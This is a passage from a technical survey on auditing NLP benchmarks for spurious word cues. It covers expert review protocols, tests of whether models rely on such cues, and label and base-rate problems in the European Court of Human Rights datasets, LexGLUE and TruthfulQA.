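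Since expert time is expensive, Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They gave the 30 sets of passages to Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, all of which have downloadable weights. Without examples, Llama's verdicts matched Expert B's most closely, with a kappa of 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient and 0.29 on whether they supported the outcome. Gemma scored −0.03 and −0.23. Adding four examples of Expert B's verdicts on other cases raised Gemma's scores to 0.20 and 0.15 but lowered Llama's to 0.30 and 0.12.

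With only 30 sets, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Llama's best score runs from 0.05 to 0.71. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. An auditor who wants to use a newer model could have experts sort part of the word list first, then check the model against their verdicts.

### Sorting words in other fields

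Researchers in other fields have measured agreement on words directly. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) studied hate speech on four online platforms. They ranked tokens by the strength of their association with hateful posts across the platforms. Two people with experience in the subject then labeled the top 200, using five sample posts for each token. They were asked whether the token was potentially hateful and whether it referred to a minority identity, but not whether it was spurious.

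The two answers sort the words into four groups. A slur is potentially hateful and refers to a minority, while "idiots" is potentially hateful but doesn't refer to a minority. "Muslim" refers to a minority without being hateful, and "people" is neither hateful nor a reference to a minority. The last two are spurious signs of hate speech, but relying on "muslim" also makes a classifier unfair to Muslims.

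Kappa was 0.69 before the annotators discussed their disagreements and 0.83 afterwards. Some disagreements came from mistakes. Others came from word fragments, which are often ambiguous, or from differences of interpretation that discussion did not settle. Ramponi and Tonelli released the annotators' separate labels for these cases.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had two people label predictive words from film reviews, book reviews, online comments and tweets. A word counted as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in choosing the label. Unlike Ichim's criterion, this one refers to the label, so "detained" would probably count as genuine in task B. The annotators agreed on about 96% of the words, and most of their disagreements came from slang and abbreviations. Of the 713 words in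 the final lists, 321 (45%) were spurious. If each annotator marked a similar share as spurious, 96% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.92.

| Study | What the reviewers judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Which words to mark in court cases | κ = 0.24 |
| Namazov and colleagues | Short fragments of court cases | α = 0.73 and 0.53 |
| Ramponi and Tonelli | 200 tokens, with sample posts | κ = 0.69, then 0.83 after discussion |
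| Wang and Culotta | Predictive words from reviews and online posts | 96% (κ about 0.92) |

The tasks differ too much to support the conclusion that lawyers disagree more than other people. Judging a given item is easier than choosing words from a long text, which may explain much of the gap between the two legal studies. Wang and Culotta don't explain how they chose which words to label. If they left out unclear ones, agreement would be higher than on a complete list.

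Wang and Culotta used the labels to train a program to sort further words. For each occurrence of a word, the program looks for a similar context without that word and checks whether that text has a different label. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive, but the closest match, which has "rare" instead of "refreshing", is negative, so "refreshing" is probably genuine. Replacing "spielberg" with "kevin" doesn't change the label, so "spielberg" is probably spurious. The program's AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It often misclassified words too rare to have good matches.

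That is accurate enough to help decide which words an expert should see first, but not to replace the expert. It would probably work less well on court cases than on film reviews. Two reviews with similar sentences may differ in only a few words, but two cases with a similar sentence may differ in thousands, any of which could explain their different labels.

Using a fixed word list as a substitute takes even less effort. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) examines offensive tweets, treating the words in a hate speech lexicon as genuine and looking for artifacts among the rest. "Trash" was not in the lexicon, so it ended up among the artifacts, although it is often an insult. Wang and Culotta found similar gaps when they tried a sentiment lexicon. It lacked "typo", which is a complaint in a book review, and it couldn't be used to distinguish a funny joke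 from a film that "is a joke".

Experts can also introduce shortcuts when they write data. Physicians rather than crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for MedNLI, an inference dataset based on patient notes. *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (2018), which introduced the dataset, reports that the partial-input classifier of Gururangan and colleagues scored 61.9 on it, between its results on SNLI and MultiNLI. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) confirms that the dataset contains artifacts and identifies some of their features. It seems sensible to choose reviewers who did not write the data, since writers may not notice their own habits.

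### A protocol for the review

The protocol below combines methods from these studies with some additions. "Tested" means a study measured agreement with and without the step, and "used" means a study included the step but didn't make that comparison.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Define the label precisely, including the part of the article at issue | Recommendation, supported by the lower agreement in RaVE when this information was missing |
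| Try the instructions on a small sample and revise them | Used in both legal studies |
| Show the word with about five sample texts | Used by Ramponi and Tonelli |
| Have at least two reviewers work separately | Used in all four studies |
| Hide which label the word predicts until the reviewer has given a verdict | Recommendation |
| Allow "depends on context" and "unsure" as answers | Recommendation; Namazov and colleagues recorded confidence levels |
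| Ask for a short written reason | Used by Namazov and colleagues |
| Discuss disagreements | Tested by Ramponi and Tonelli; kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.83 |
| Publish all verdicts, including accepted and disputed words | Recommendation; Ramponi and Tonelli released disputed labels |

Higher agreement after discussion doesn't prove that the final verdicts are better. One reviewer may simply have persuaded the other, so the auditor should keep the original answers as well.

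Hiding the label guards against explanations made up after the fact. A lawyer who knows that "represented" predicts non-violation may think of a reason why it should, such as that applicants with lawyers bring weaker complaints. The reviewer would first see the task, the total number of cases with the word, and sample sentences drawn equally from both classes. After recording a verdict, the reviewer would see how many of those cases have each label, and could change the verdict by giving a reason. Xu and colleagues similarly asked their experts to predict the outcome instead of showing it to them, because an expert who disagrees with a given outcome may give a biased explanation. In the study by Namazov and colleagues, by contrast, Expert A knew that the court had found a violation.

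"Depends on context" is meant for words such as "investigation" and "not", which matter to the reasoning but don't settle the label alone. To identify them, an expert would ask whether changing the word could change the correct label, and whether the word alone would justify the label. If the answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, the verdict is "depends on context". Only a word that gets "no" to both is spurious.

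Two reviewers are enough to reveal disagreement, and a third can break ties. Agreement estimates from a short list are imprecise. With 50 words, half of them spurious, a kappa of 0.7 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. With 200 words, the interval is about 0.6 to 0.8. The auditor can mix in some words that don't predict the label. If reviewers reject these as often as the candidates, the rejections are due more to single words meaning little to a lawyer than to problems in the dataset.

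Court judgments offer more evidence about words that remain in dispute. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, used a dataset of about 11,000 cases, which for 2,770 of them identifies the facts the judges referred to in their reasoning. An auditor could check whether a disputed word occurs more often in those facts than in the others. This is untested as a way to sort words, and a passage that judges cite will also contain irrelevant words, so the result should only inform the reviewers' decision. If they still disagree, the auditor can include the word when testing a model but leave it in the training data.

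## Testing whether a trained model relies on the words

A shallow tree and a neural model trained on the same cases can use different words. The expert's list contains spurious words that a model could use, and the auditor still has to test which of them a given model uses. These tests differ in how much work they take and in how well they rule out other explanations.

| Test | What the auditor does | What a clear effect shows | Main weakness |
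|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion or deletion | Adds the word to real texts or removes it, then compares predictions | The change to the text alters the prediction | The new text may be unnatural, or other cues may remain |
| Single-word input | Gives the model one word and nothing else | The model links the word to a label when there is no context | Real texts have context |
| Attribution | Calculates how much each word contributed to a prediction | The word contributed, as the chosen method defines contribution | Methods define it differently, and a person has to interpret the scores |
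| Verified edit | Rewrites texts without the cue, checks that the correct label is unchanged, then compares predictions | The prediction depends on wording that the edit removed | An edit changes other things too, and a null result is hard to interpret |

### Adding and removing words

A tiny decision tree had picked out the word "represented". When T.Y.S.S and colleagues inserted it into the facts of a case in which the court had found a violation, their much larger trained neural models changed the predicted label.

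The group doesn't report how many cases they tried or how many predictions flipped, so we know the word can flip a prediction but not how often. A fuller test would start with a few hundred violation cases that the model classifies correctly and make two copies of each. One copy would get a natural sentence containing the word, and the other a control sentence of the same length. If the word flipped 60 of 200 predictions (30%, with a standard error of about 3 points) and the control flipped four, the auditor could attribute most of the flips to the word. The test would also record changes in probability, since a fall from 95% to 60% doesn't change the predicted label.

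T.Y.S.S and colleagues tested whether a model relied on paragraph numbers, which start higher in violation cases, by deleting them from the whole test set of task J. The baseline model, trained on texts with the numbers, had a macro-F1 of 81.23. Without retraining, its score on the edited texts fell to 51.16, close to the 49.1 for random guessing. A model trained from the start on texts without numbers scored 82.67. The remaining text, which included other shortcuts such as "represented", evidently held enough information to match the baseline's original score, but the baseline had still come to depend on the numbers.

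Some of the 30-point drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since the baseline was trained only on cases with paragraph numbers. A change in format can lower a model's accuracy even if the missing part carried no signal. One could separate this effect from reliance on the numbers by renumbering every test case from 1, which keeps the format but removes the difference between the classes. If the model then labelled most violation cases "non-violation", the numbers themselves would be the cause.

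Inserting a word shows whether it is enough to change a prediction, and deleting it shows whether the prediction depends on it. A deletion can have no effect because the model can use other words in the text instead. For example, a model that recognises the opening sentence of inadmissible cases could still do so from "lawyer" and "practising" after "represented" is deleted. Deleting the whole sentence, or all the listed words at once, is safer.

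### One word as the whole input

Gardner and colleagues tested trained models on single words without context. They used ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, trained on SNLI, and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. They gave the model each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged its probabilities for the label in question. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest, excluding words that occurred fewer than 20 times.

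On SNLI, words with high *z* raised the average probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral, relative to words with low *z*. Many of these words, such as "there" for entailment and "for" and "to" for neutral, are not obvious giveaways. The model had therefore picked up mild biases as well as extreme ones like that of "nobody".

For entailment on RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think this is probably because RTE has about a hundredth of SNLI's data. Since *z* grows with the dataset, the two groups of RTE words probably differed less to begin with. But the two experiments also used different models, so dataset size may not fully explain the smaller difference.

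The researchers chose these odd inputs because swapping words in real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense. They acknowledge that the result may not fully reflect how a model treats the words in context. A model could lean towards "contradiction" when given "nobody" alone and still classify most full sentences correctly. The test is best used to rank a long list of words, so that only the top ones need a more demanding test.

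### Attribution

Attribution methods work on the original text and divide a prediction among its words. T.Y.S.S and colleagues used integrated gradients. The method starts from a blank input *x*′, moves in small steps to the real input *x*, and adds up how strongly the model's output *F* responds to each part of the input along the way:

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα.

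The scores of all the parts add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference between the outputs for the real and blank inputs. A positive score means the word pushed the prediction towards the label.

A word can get a high score even if it has no effect on its own. Suppose the output is *F* = *ab*, where *a* and *b* are 1 if two particular words are present and 0 otherwise, so neither word has any effect without the other. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient for *a* equals *b*, which rises from 0 to 1, so its integral is 0.5. Both words therefore get a score of 0.5. They would get the same scores if *F* were (*a* + *b*)/2, but then inserting just one of them would change the output.

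In the court models, a few scattered words scored highest, many of which the decision trees had also used. Words at the start of sentences also scored highly. T.Y.S.S and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were counting sentences, which would let them use text length. That is plausible, but sentence openings also contain names and recurring phrases such as "The applicant", which could explain the high scores. Appending a few uninformative sentences to each case would test the sentence-counting explanation more directly.

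The group also compared the word scores with passages that experts had marked. They combined the scores for each paragraph, took as many top-scoring paragraphs as the expert had marked, and calculated what share of them the expert had chosen. On 50 test cases in task J, the baseline model's share was 29.7%, compared with 28.2% for random paragraphs. In the other three tasks it was between 39% and 41%, compared with 36.7% for random paragraphs. With standard errors of about 3 points, these figures are hard to distinguish from chance. They are consistent with a model that relies on shortcuts, but also with a sound model whose reasoning the attribution method failed to capture. T.Y.S.S and colleagues describe the reliability of such methods as an open research problem.

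Attribution and deletion can give very different results. In *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* (2024), Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined Legal-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on the LexGLUE human rights cases. They masked one word at a time, recorded how much the score for the correct label fell, and collected the 5% of words in each case that caused the largest drops. The most common words in this collection were "the", "of", "to" and punctuation marks, and the researchers concluded that the model bases its judgments on words with hardly any meaning. But masking a single function word or punctuation mark changed at most 0.4% of the model's predictions.

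The list of common words is weaker evidence than it looks. "The" and the full stop are also the most common items in the training texts, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpreted the matching shape of the two frequency distributions as a bias that the model absorbed from the data. However, a random 5% of the words in each case would have much the same distribution. Showing that the model favours "the" would require dividing the word's count in the top 5% by its count in the whole text.

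The top 5% of words alone preserved 92% of the model's performance. This figure is probably too high, because the words were selected by their effect on the score for the correct label, so the selection contained information about the answer. A fair comparison would select words by their effect on the score for the label the model predicted and include a random 5% as a control.

The deletion results also have limits. A long judgment contains hundreds of commas, so masking one is a weak test of whether the model uses punctuation in general. The results also vary by model. Masking a single word changed 18% of Longformer's predictions in task A, compared with 0.4% of Legal-BERT's.

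Removing the number at the start of the text changed only 0.2% of Legal-BERT's predictions in task A, whereas removing all the paragraph numbers in task J severely reduced the performance of the court study's baseline. The second test removed more, but the datasets also differ. LexGLUE has no inadmissible cases, so a low first number doesn't reveal the label there. Whether a model relies on a cue depends on its training data as much as on its design, and a test result for one dataset doesn't carry over to another.

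Attribution is least useful for finding a shortcut that nobody suspects. An auditor who has a list of words from the decision trees can check whether those words get high attribution scores. Without a list, the auditor sees different highlighted words in every text and must guess what they have in common. If the cue is text length, no single word represents it, and its effect may be spread over every sentence.

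### Edits that keep the correct label

Ravuru and Srivastava combined discovery and testing in one automatic pipeline, UNMASK. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI, in these steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels, in batches of 40. For each batch it proposes up to five surface patterns, each with a line of code that can detect the pattern in any pair. This produced 625 patterns.
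2. The pipeline removes duplicates and runs the code on sample pairs. Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o corrects it if necessary. After a second round of removing duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
3. The statistical filter described earlier, with Fisher's exact test and a separate sample for replication, removes patterns without a stable link to a label. The pipeline ranks the rest by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps ten.
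4. A screening test looks at real pairs that contain the pattern but have a different correct label from the one it usually goes with. If the model predicts the usual label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the next step.
5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the original label. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
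6. The pipeline compares the model's probability for the associated label before and after each edit. A pattern counts as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test, which compares the average change with its variation, gives a probability below 0.01.

In the inference experiment, all ten patterns passed the screening on both models. The edits then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. The table shows seven of the ten patterns. The language model fees for the experiment came to less than ten dollars, mostly for the edits.

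| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average change for BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words in common | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
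| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The pattern in the last row has the highest odds ratio, and neither model passed the test for it. Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but this pattern, which they cite as proof, is a poor example. Its result should be "not established", because it was tested on only 27 pairs. Its average effect on BERT was almost as large as that of negation, which was tested on 421. The researchers calculate that a test with 27 pairs would detect an effect of the observed size only 34% of the time. That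 figure appears to assume a significance level of 0.05. At the 0.01 level that the pipeline requires, the chance is roughly 15%. About 70 pairs with the same average and spread would have been enough to pass.

RoBERTa's results support the claim better. For the pattern with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, RoBERTa's average change in probability was almost exactly zero (*t* = −0.11), while BERT's probability fell by 6.8 points on the same 78 edits. The two models were trained on the same data but seem to differ in how much they rely on these words.

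### What else an edit changes

A confirmed pattern may not be a cue on its own. If a pair contains several of the ten patterns, the pipeline tries to remove them all together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat the measured change as an upper limit on each pattern's effect. Some patterns can't be separated. Every hypothesis with "no" or "none" also matches the general negation pattern, so BERT may respond to the narrower pattern only because it responds to negation.

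The size of the edit matters too. GPT-4o has to rewrite much of the text to leave a premise and hypothesis with no more than two words in common, counting words like "the". Patterns of this kind have the largest effects in the table. The edited pairs also came from MultiNLI's training data. A model may be especially confident about pairs it was trained on, so any rewording could lower its confidence. A placebo edit, which rewords a pair just as much but leaves the pattern in place, would measure the effect of rewording alone.

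Some edits may also have changed the correct label. When a person checked 50 of the accepted inference edits, 45 clearly kept the label and five were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a model that understood every sentence would lower its probability of "contradiction" from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on those pairs. The average fall across all pairs would be about 10 points, which is as large as many of the effects in the table. The true distortion is probably smaller, because the borderline edits were not outright reversals. RoBERTa's near-zero result is also evidence against this explanation for BERT's 6.8 points, because a change of label should have affected both models.

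Other problems make the effects look too small. In one published example, the original hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version says that they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". The code counts this as free of negation because its word list contains "can't" and "not" but lacks "cannot". A model that relied on negation could still use "cannot", and its prediction would hardly change.

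Many of these difficulties don't arise with irrelevant words like "represented". An auditor can delete the formulaic sentence that contains the word from a court case without having to rephrase it, and a lawyer can easily confirm that the deletion doesn't affect whether the state violated a right. Verified edits are harder to make and interpret when the word contributes to the correct answer.

### The sentiment experiment

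Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the pipeline on BERT models for two sets of film reviews, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (full reviews). For each set, the filter again selected ten patterns, which were lists of words such as "superb" and "excellent" for positive reviews or "stupid" and "crap" for negative ones, with average odds ratios of about 5. Only five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred in enough texts to be tested. The edits confirmed none of them, and the average change was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

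The researchers had expected this and regard it as a success for the method. In their view, sentiment words express what the task measures, so a test for shortcuts should reject them. Elsewhere they also describe the words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore", but the experiment doesn't show that. If an edit removes "terrible" from a negative review that has to stay negative, the new text must convey the criticism in other words, which BERT can use instead. The result shows that BERT doesn't need one particular expression of dislike when others are available.

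Even a model that only counts words could pass as unaffected. Suppose each critical word adds 1 to the log-odds that a review is negative and each word of praise subtracts 1. A review with six critical words and one word of praise has log-odds of 5, or a 99.3% probability of being negative. If an edit removes one critical word without replacing it, the log-odds fall to 4 and the probability to 98.2%. This 1.1-point change is well below the 3-point threshold, although the model's prediction depends entirely on such words. Measuring changes in log-odds would avoid part of this problem, but not the part caused by replacement words.

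Another result from the same experiment suggests that BERT does use this kind of information. When the researchers erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to the eight IMDB patterns, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. However, they believe the erasure also removed more general sentiment information.

A better test would put a sentiment word where it has no bearing on the reviewer's verdict. One could add a sentence to a favourable review saying that the hero survives "a terrible storm", then replace "terrible" with "sudden" for comparison. If the predicted probability of "positive" fell further with "terrible" than with "sudden", the model would be reacting to "terrible" without regard to what the word describes.

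The results on online comments also suggest that the pipeline does not reject legitimate cues. When the models had to detect toxic comments, the edits confirmed all ten patterns for both BERT and RoBERTa. The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". When GPT-4o removed them with edits meant to keep the comments toxic, BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 67 points on average. Most people would consider an insult a good reason to call a comment toxic, just as they would consider "superb" a good reason to call a review positive.

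Redundancy probably explains the difference. A long review repeats its verdict in many ways, whereas a short comment may contain a single insult, and the rewritten version may be hostile only by implication. In both cases, the test measures only whether the model depends on certain wording. An expert still has to judge whether that wording should matter.

### Larger language models

BERT and RoBERTa learned each task from thousands of labelled examples. Many people now classify text by giving a large language model an instruction instead, with few or no examples. A model used this way is not fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, so there is less reason to expect it to associate "represented" with "non-violation". It may still respond to irrelevant words because of its earlier training.

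Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, looked for such responses in four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them trained specifically for law. They used English and Chinese criminal cases and human rights cases from LexGLUE, with 100 cases from each dataset. Two senior lawyers chose ten phrases from each case. Then 16 legal experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden, for instance because it described a different defendant's actions.

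The researchers masked the ten phrases in every possible combination, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of a case, and recorded the log-odds *v* that the model would produce the judgment. From these they calculated the effect of each phrase and the extra effect of each combination. In the simplest version of the calculation, the extra effect of two phrases *a* and *b* is

*v*(*a*, *b*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(neither).

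If this is zero, the model simply adds up what the two phrases contribute separately, as a bag-of-words classifier would.

In all four models, more than half of the effects were unreliable, meaning they came from irrelevant or forbidden phrases. Most involved only a few phrases at a time, and about 60% cancelled one another out. In one case, Andy chased and bit Charlie, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly judged that Andy had committed assault, but "with a shovel" raised its score for that judgment by 0.93, about twice as much as "slightly injured", which described what Andy had done.

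The share of unreliable effects depends heavily on how the researchers defined them. If the model needs several phrases together to produce an effect, the whole effect counts as unreliable even when only one phrase is forbidden and the rest are relevant. The annotators also marked "had an argument" as irrelevant to an assault, although it gives useful context. The masked versions are unnatural, much like the single-word inputs.

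In one robbery case, SaulLM's judgment was "robbery" when the victim was a judge. The judgment became "not mentioned" when Chen, Huang and colleagues changed the victim's occupation to "a volunteer" or "a programmer", but stayed the same for "a lawyer" and "a policeman". Like the "represented" test, this substitution test covers only a single case, but it shows that a model with billions of parameters can change its answer because of one irrelevant word.

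Rates of reliance measured in one model still can't be assumed to hold for another. RoBERTa is about the same size as BERT, but its more thorough pretraining alone made a large difference in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments. They tested both models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. In some pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it, as when "the judge thanked the lawyer" becomes "the lawyer thanked the judge". BERT got 10% of these pairs right and RoBERTa 81%, even though the edits had confirmed that both models use word overlap. Better pretraining didn't bring a similar improvement on toxic comments, where the two models responded almost equally strongly to words for religious and ethnic groups.

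Fine-tuning a large model on a benchmark's labels trains it, like BERT, to use whatever predicts them, so the audit's word list remains a sensible starting point. A model given only an instruction, without fine-tuning, may be unaffected by most of the listed words but respond to others, such as occupations, that have no link to the label in the dataset. An auditor would then need to add words that lawyers regard as improper grounds for a decision, whether or not a tree selected them. Integrated gradients require access to a model's internal values, which companies often don't provide, but insertions, deletions and verified edits require only its answers.

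## What audits have shown about particular benchmarks

Inserting or deleting a word tests one trained model, but people who read benchmark scores usually want to know more broadly whether a high score means that a system has the ability being tested. A benchmark has construct validity if its score measures what it is supposed to measure. A score on task J, for example, is supposed to measure how well a classifier can tell from the facts of a case whether a state violated someone's rights.

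An audit can lead to three different conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The labels are wrong | A check of individual labels against a better source, such as the court's own conclusions |
| A system can solve the task without the intended reasoning | A classifier that lacks necessary information, or uses only irrelevant features, and still scores well on held-out examples |
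| A particular model's score is inflated | A test of that model, such as verified edits or a version of the benchmark on which the shortcut fails |

None of these conclusions implies the others. A dataset can have perfect labels and still be solvable by counting words, and a model might not use a shortcut that would have raised its score.

### Wrong labels in the court cases

T.Y.S.S and colleagues found a labelling fault by tracing the word "represented" to the opening sentence of inadmissible cases, which made up 2,608 of the 3,549 training cases labelled "non-violation". Recognising the fault required knowing what inadmissibility means, because the correlation would have looked identical if the court had used the same wording only in genuine non-violation judgments.

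Namazov and colleagues later checked the labels in all three parts of the dataset. The last row of the table is the total minus their counts.

| Cases with the label "non-violation" | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,549 | 690 | 1,024 |
| Genuine non-violations | 652 | 109 | 382 |
| Wholly inadmissible | 2,612 | 527 | 631 |
| Partly inadmissible | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| Remainder | 261 | 51 | 6 |

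Only 18% of the training cases labelled negative are genuine negatives. The rest are presumably mostly what Namazov and colleagues call implicit violations, where the court's conclusion does not match keywords such as "violation". For example, a conclusion may mention only an award of compensation, which implies that the court found a violation.

Whether the inadmissible cases are mislabeled depends on what "non-violation" means. If it means only that the court did not find a violation, the label is correct. If it means that the state respected the applicant's rights, the label has no basis, because the court never examined the matter. Cases with an implicit violation are mislabeled under either meaning.

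The effect on scores could be large. A classifier that recognised every wholly inadmissible case and predicted "violation" for everything else would be right about all 1,974 violation cases and 631 inadmissible ones in the test set, and wrong about the other 393. Its F1 would be 90.9 for "violation" and 76.3 for "non-violation", giving a macro-F1 of 83.6. That is higher than the neural baseline of T.Y.S.S and colleagues (81.2) and the best model in the paper that introduced the dataset (82.0). Yet this classifier could not tell violations from genuine non-violations. If the negative class contained only the 382 genuine non-violations, its macro-F1 would be 45.6.

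Real models don't recognise inadmissible cases perfectly, so this calculation doesn't show that they have learned nothing else. But the score alone doesn't show whether a model understands human rights law or only detects inadmissibility.

To get better labels, Namazov and colleagues went back to the court's database. They started with about 390,000 entries and kept 89,000 that were in English and had usable metadata. They then left out cases that the court had declared inadmissible, struck off its list or found to be outside its jurisdiction. They counted an award of compensation as a sign of a violation, and dropped cases where the court had found the same article violated on one point but not on another. This produced the 1,573 non-violation cases mentioned earlier. On a balanced subset, a version of BERT for legal text reached an F1 of 0.77. Article 6 cases made up about a third of the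 data but half of the errors.

Even with better labels, a classifier could still use text length as a cue. Non-violation cases make up 9% of the new dataset and half of the balanced subset, and the average text is 2,800 tokens long in the full dataset but 4,300 in the subset. Non-violation cases are therefore probably longer than violation cases, the reverse of the pattern in task J.

The labelling fault is much rarer in the 2021 dataset from which LexGLUE took its allegations. Namazov and colleagues found that 726 of its 762 negative training cases were genuine.

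### Base rates in LexGLUE

LexGLUE has a different problem, which is that the court usually upholds applicants' allegations. T.Y.S.S and colleagues report how often applicants alleged a violation of each article in the training cases, and how often the court agreed. If the court upholds a share *p* of the allegations, a rule that always predicts "violation" has precision *p* and recall 1, so its F1 for the violation class is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The last column gives this value as a percentage.

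| Article | Subject | Cases with the allegation | Allegations upheld | F1 of always predicting "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Life | 6.9% | 79% | 88 |
| 3 | Torture and ill-treatment | 19.3% | 75% | 86 |
| 5 | Liberty | 18.0% | 81% | 90 |
| 6 | Fair trial | 60.4% | 85% | 92 |
| 8 | Private and family life | 11.7% | 65% | 79 |
| 9 | Religion | 0.9% | 49% | 66 |
| 10 | Expression | 4.9% | 63% | 78 |
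| 11 | Assembly | 1.8% | 67% | 80 |
| 14 | Discrimination | 4.9% | 31% | 47 |
| 1 of Protocol 1 | Property | 17.3% | 87% | 93 |

This rule uses neither the facts nor the law, yet it would have a macro-F1 of about 80 on the training cases, or 79 after counting the few violations that nobody had alleged. In task A given B, the neural baseline received the same allegations and scored 68.2 on the test set. The comparison is rough because the court may have upheld fewer allegations in the later test cases. But the average share of upheld allegations would have to fall from 68% to about 52% for the rule to score as low as the model. Without the rule's score on the same test cases, the model's 68.2 is very weak evidence about its legal judgment.

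The stricter score of 59.0 counts only failed allegations as negatives. F1 for the violation class doesn't count correct negatives, so leaving out articles that nobody alleged were violated can't lower it. The loss of those correct predictions therefore can't fully explain the fall. The stricter score presumably averages F1 over both classes for each article. If so, the rule would get about 80 for "violation" and zero for "non-violation", or 40 overall, and the model's 59.0 would be a clear improvement.

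The same number can therefore look poor or respectable depending on a detail of the calculation. T.Y.S.S and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the conditional outcome probabilities alongside their scores and compare their systems with classifiers that exploit known distractors. A rule that copies the allegations would also be a useful comparison.

### TruthfulQA and its revision

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using questions such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds. In the main multiple-choice version, each question has one correct answer and several wrong ones. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, report that two researchers showed in 2025 that one could find many of the correct answers with test-taking tricks, without seeing the question.

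One trick relies on there being only one correct answer. Suppose one option says that a penny dropped from a skyscraper will kill someone, and another says that it is dangerous. If the first were correct, the second would be too, so the first must be wrong. The other trick is to pick the odd one out, because the wrong answers are often variations on one misconception.

The two researchers combined these tricks in a small, hand-built decision tree. It counts how many options each trick leaves and guesses at random from the smaller set. When a person judged which options each trick would eliminate, the tree's expected accuracy on 256 questions was 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. The 79.6% may be slightly too high because of a mistake in the hand labelling. When Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks without seeing the question, the tree got 66.6%.

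People chose this tree's questions, which concern relations between the answers. A tree trained on unigrams would be unlikely to discover either trick, since no single word indicates that one option implies another.

TruthfulQA's developers responded with a binary version, which pairs each correct answer with one incorrect answer. They chose incorrect answers that expressed the relevant misconception and, where possible, resembled the correct answer in length and format. They also argued that models had probably not exploited the tricks much in the past, because nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the binary version. A model that used the tricks should have benefited from the extra options in the original version.

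That argument is weak because guessing is much easier with two options. Suppose a model knows half of the answers and guesses the rest. It would score 75% on the binary version but only about 72% on the original, even though the tricks could double its success at guessing there from about 22% to 45%. The close correlation between models' scores on the two versions is better evidence because it suggests that the tricks did not greatly affect comparisons between models. The original scoring method also gave models less opportunity to use the tricks, because it compared the probabilities that a model assigned to each answer separately, whereas later users often showed the model all the options at once.

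### Surface features in the binary version

Namjoo and colleagues then audited the binary version, which has 790 questions and 1,580 answers. They described each answer with six features: whether it starts with a negation, how many negations it contains, how often it uses hedges such as "probably", how many words it has, their average length, and the share that are distinct. They trained a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and tested it only on questions it had not been trained on. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and its AUC was 0.715.

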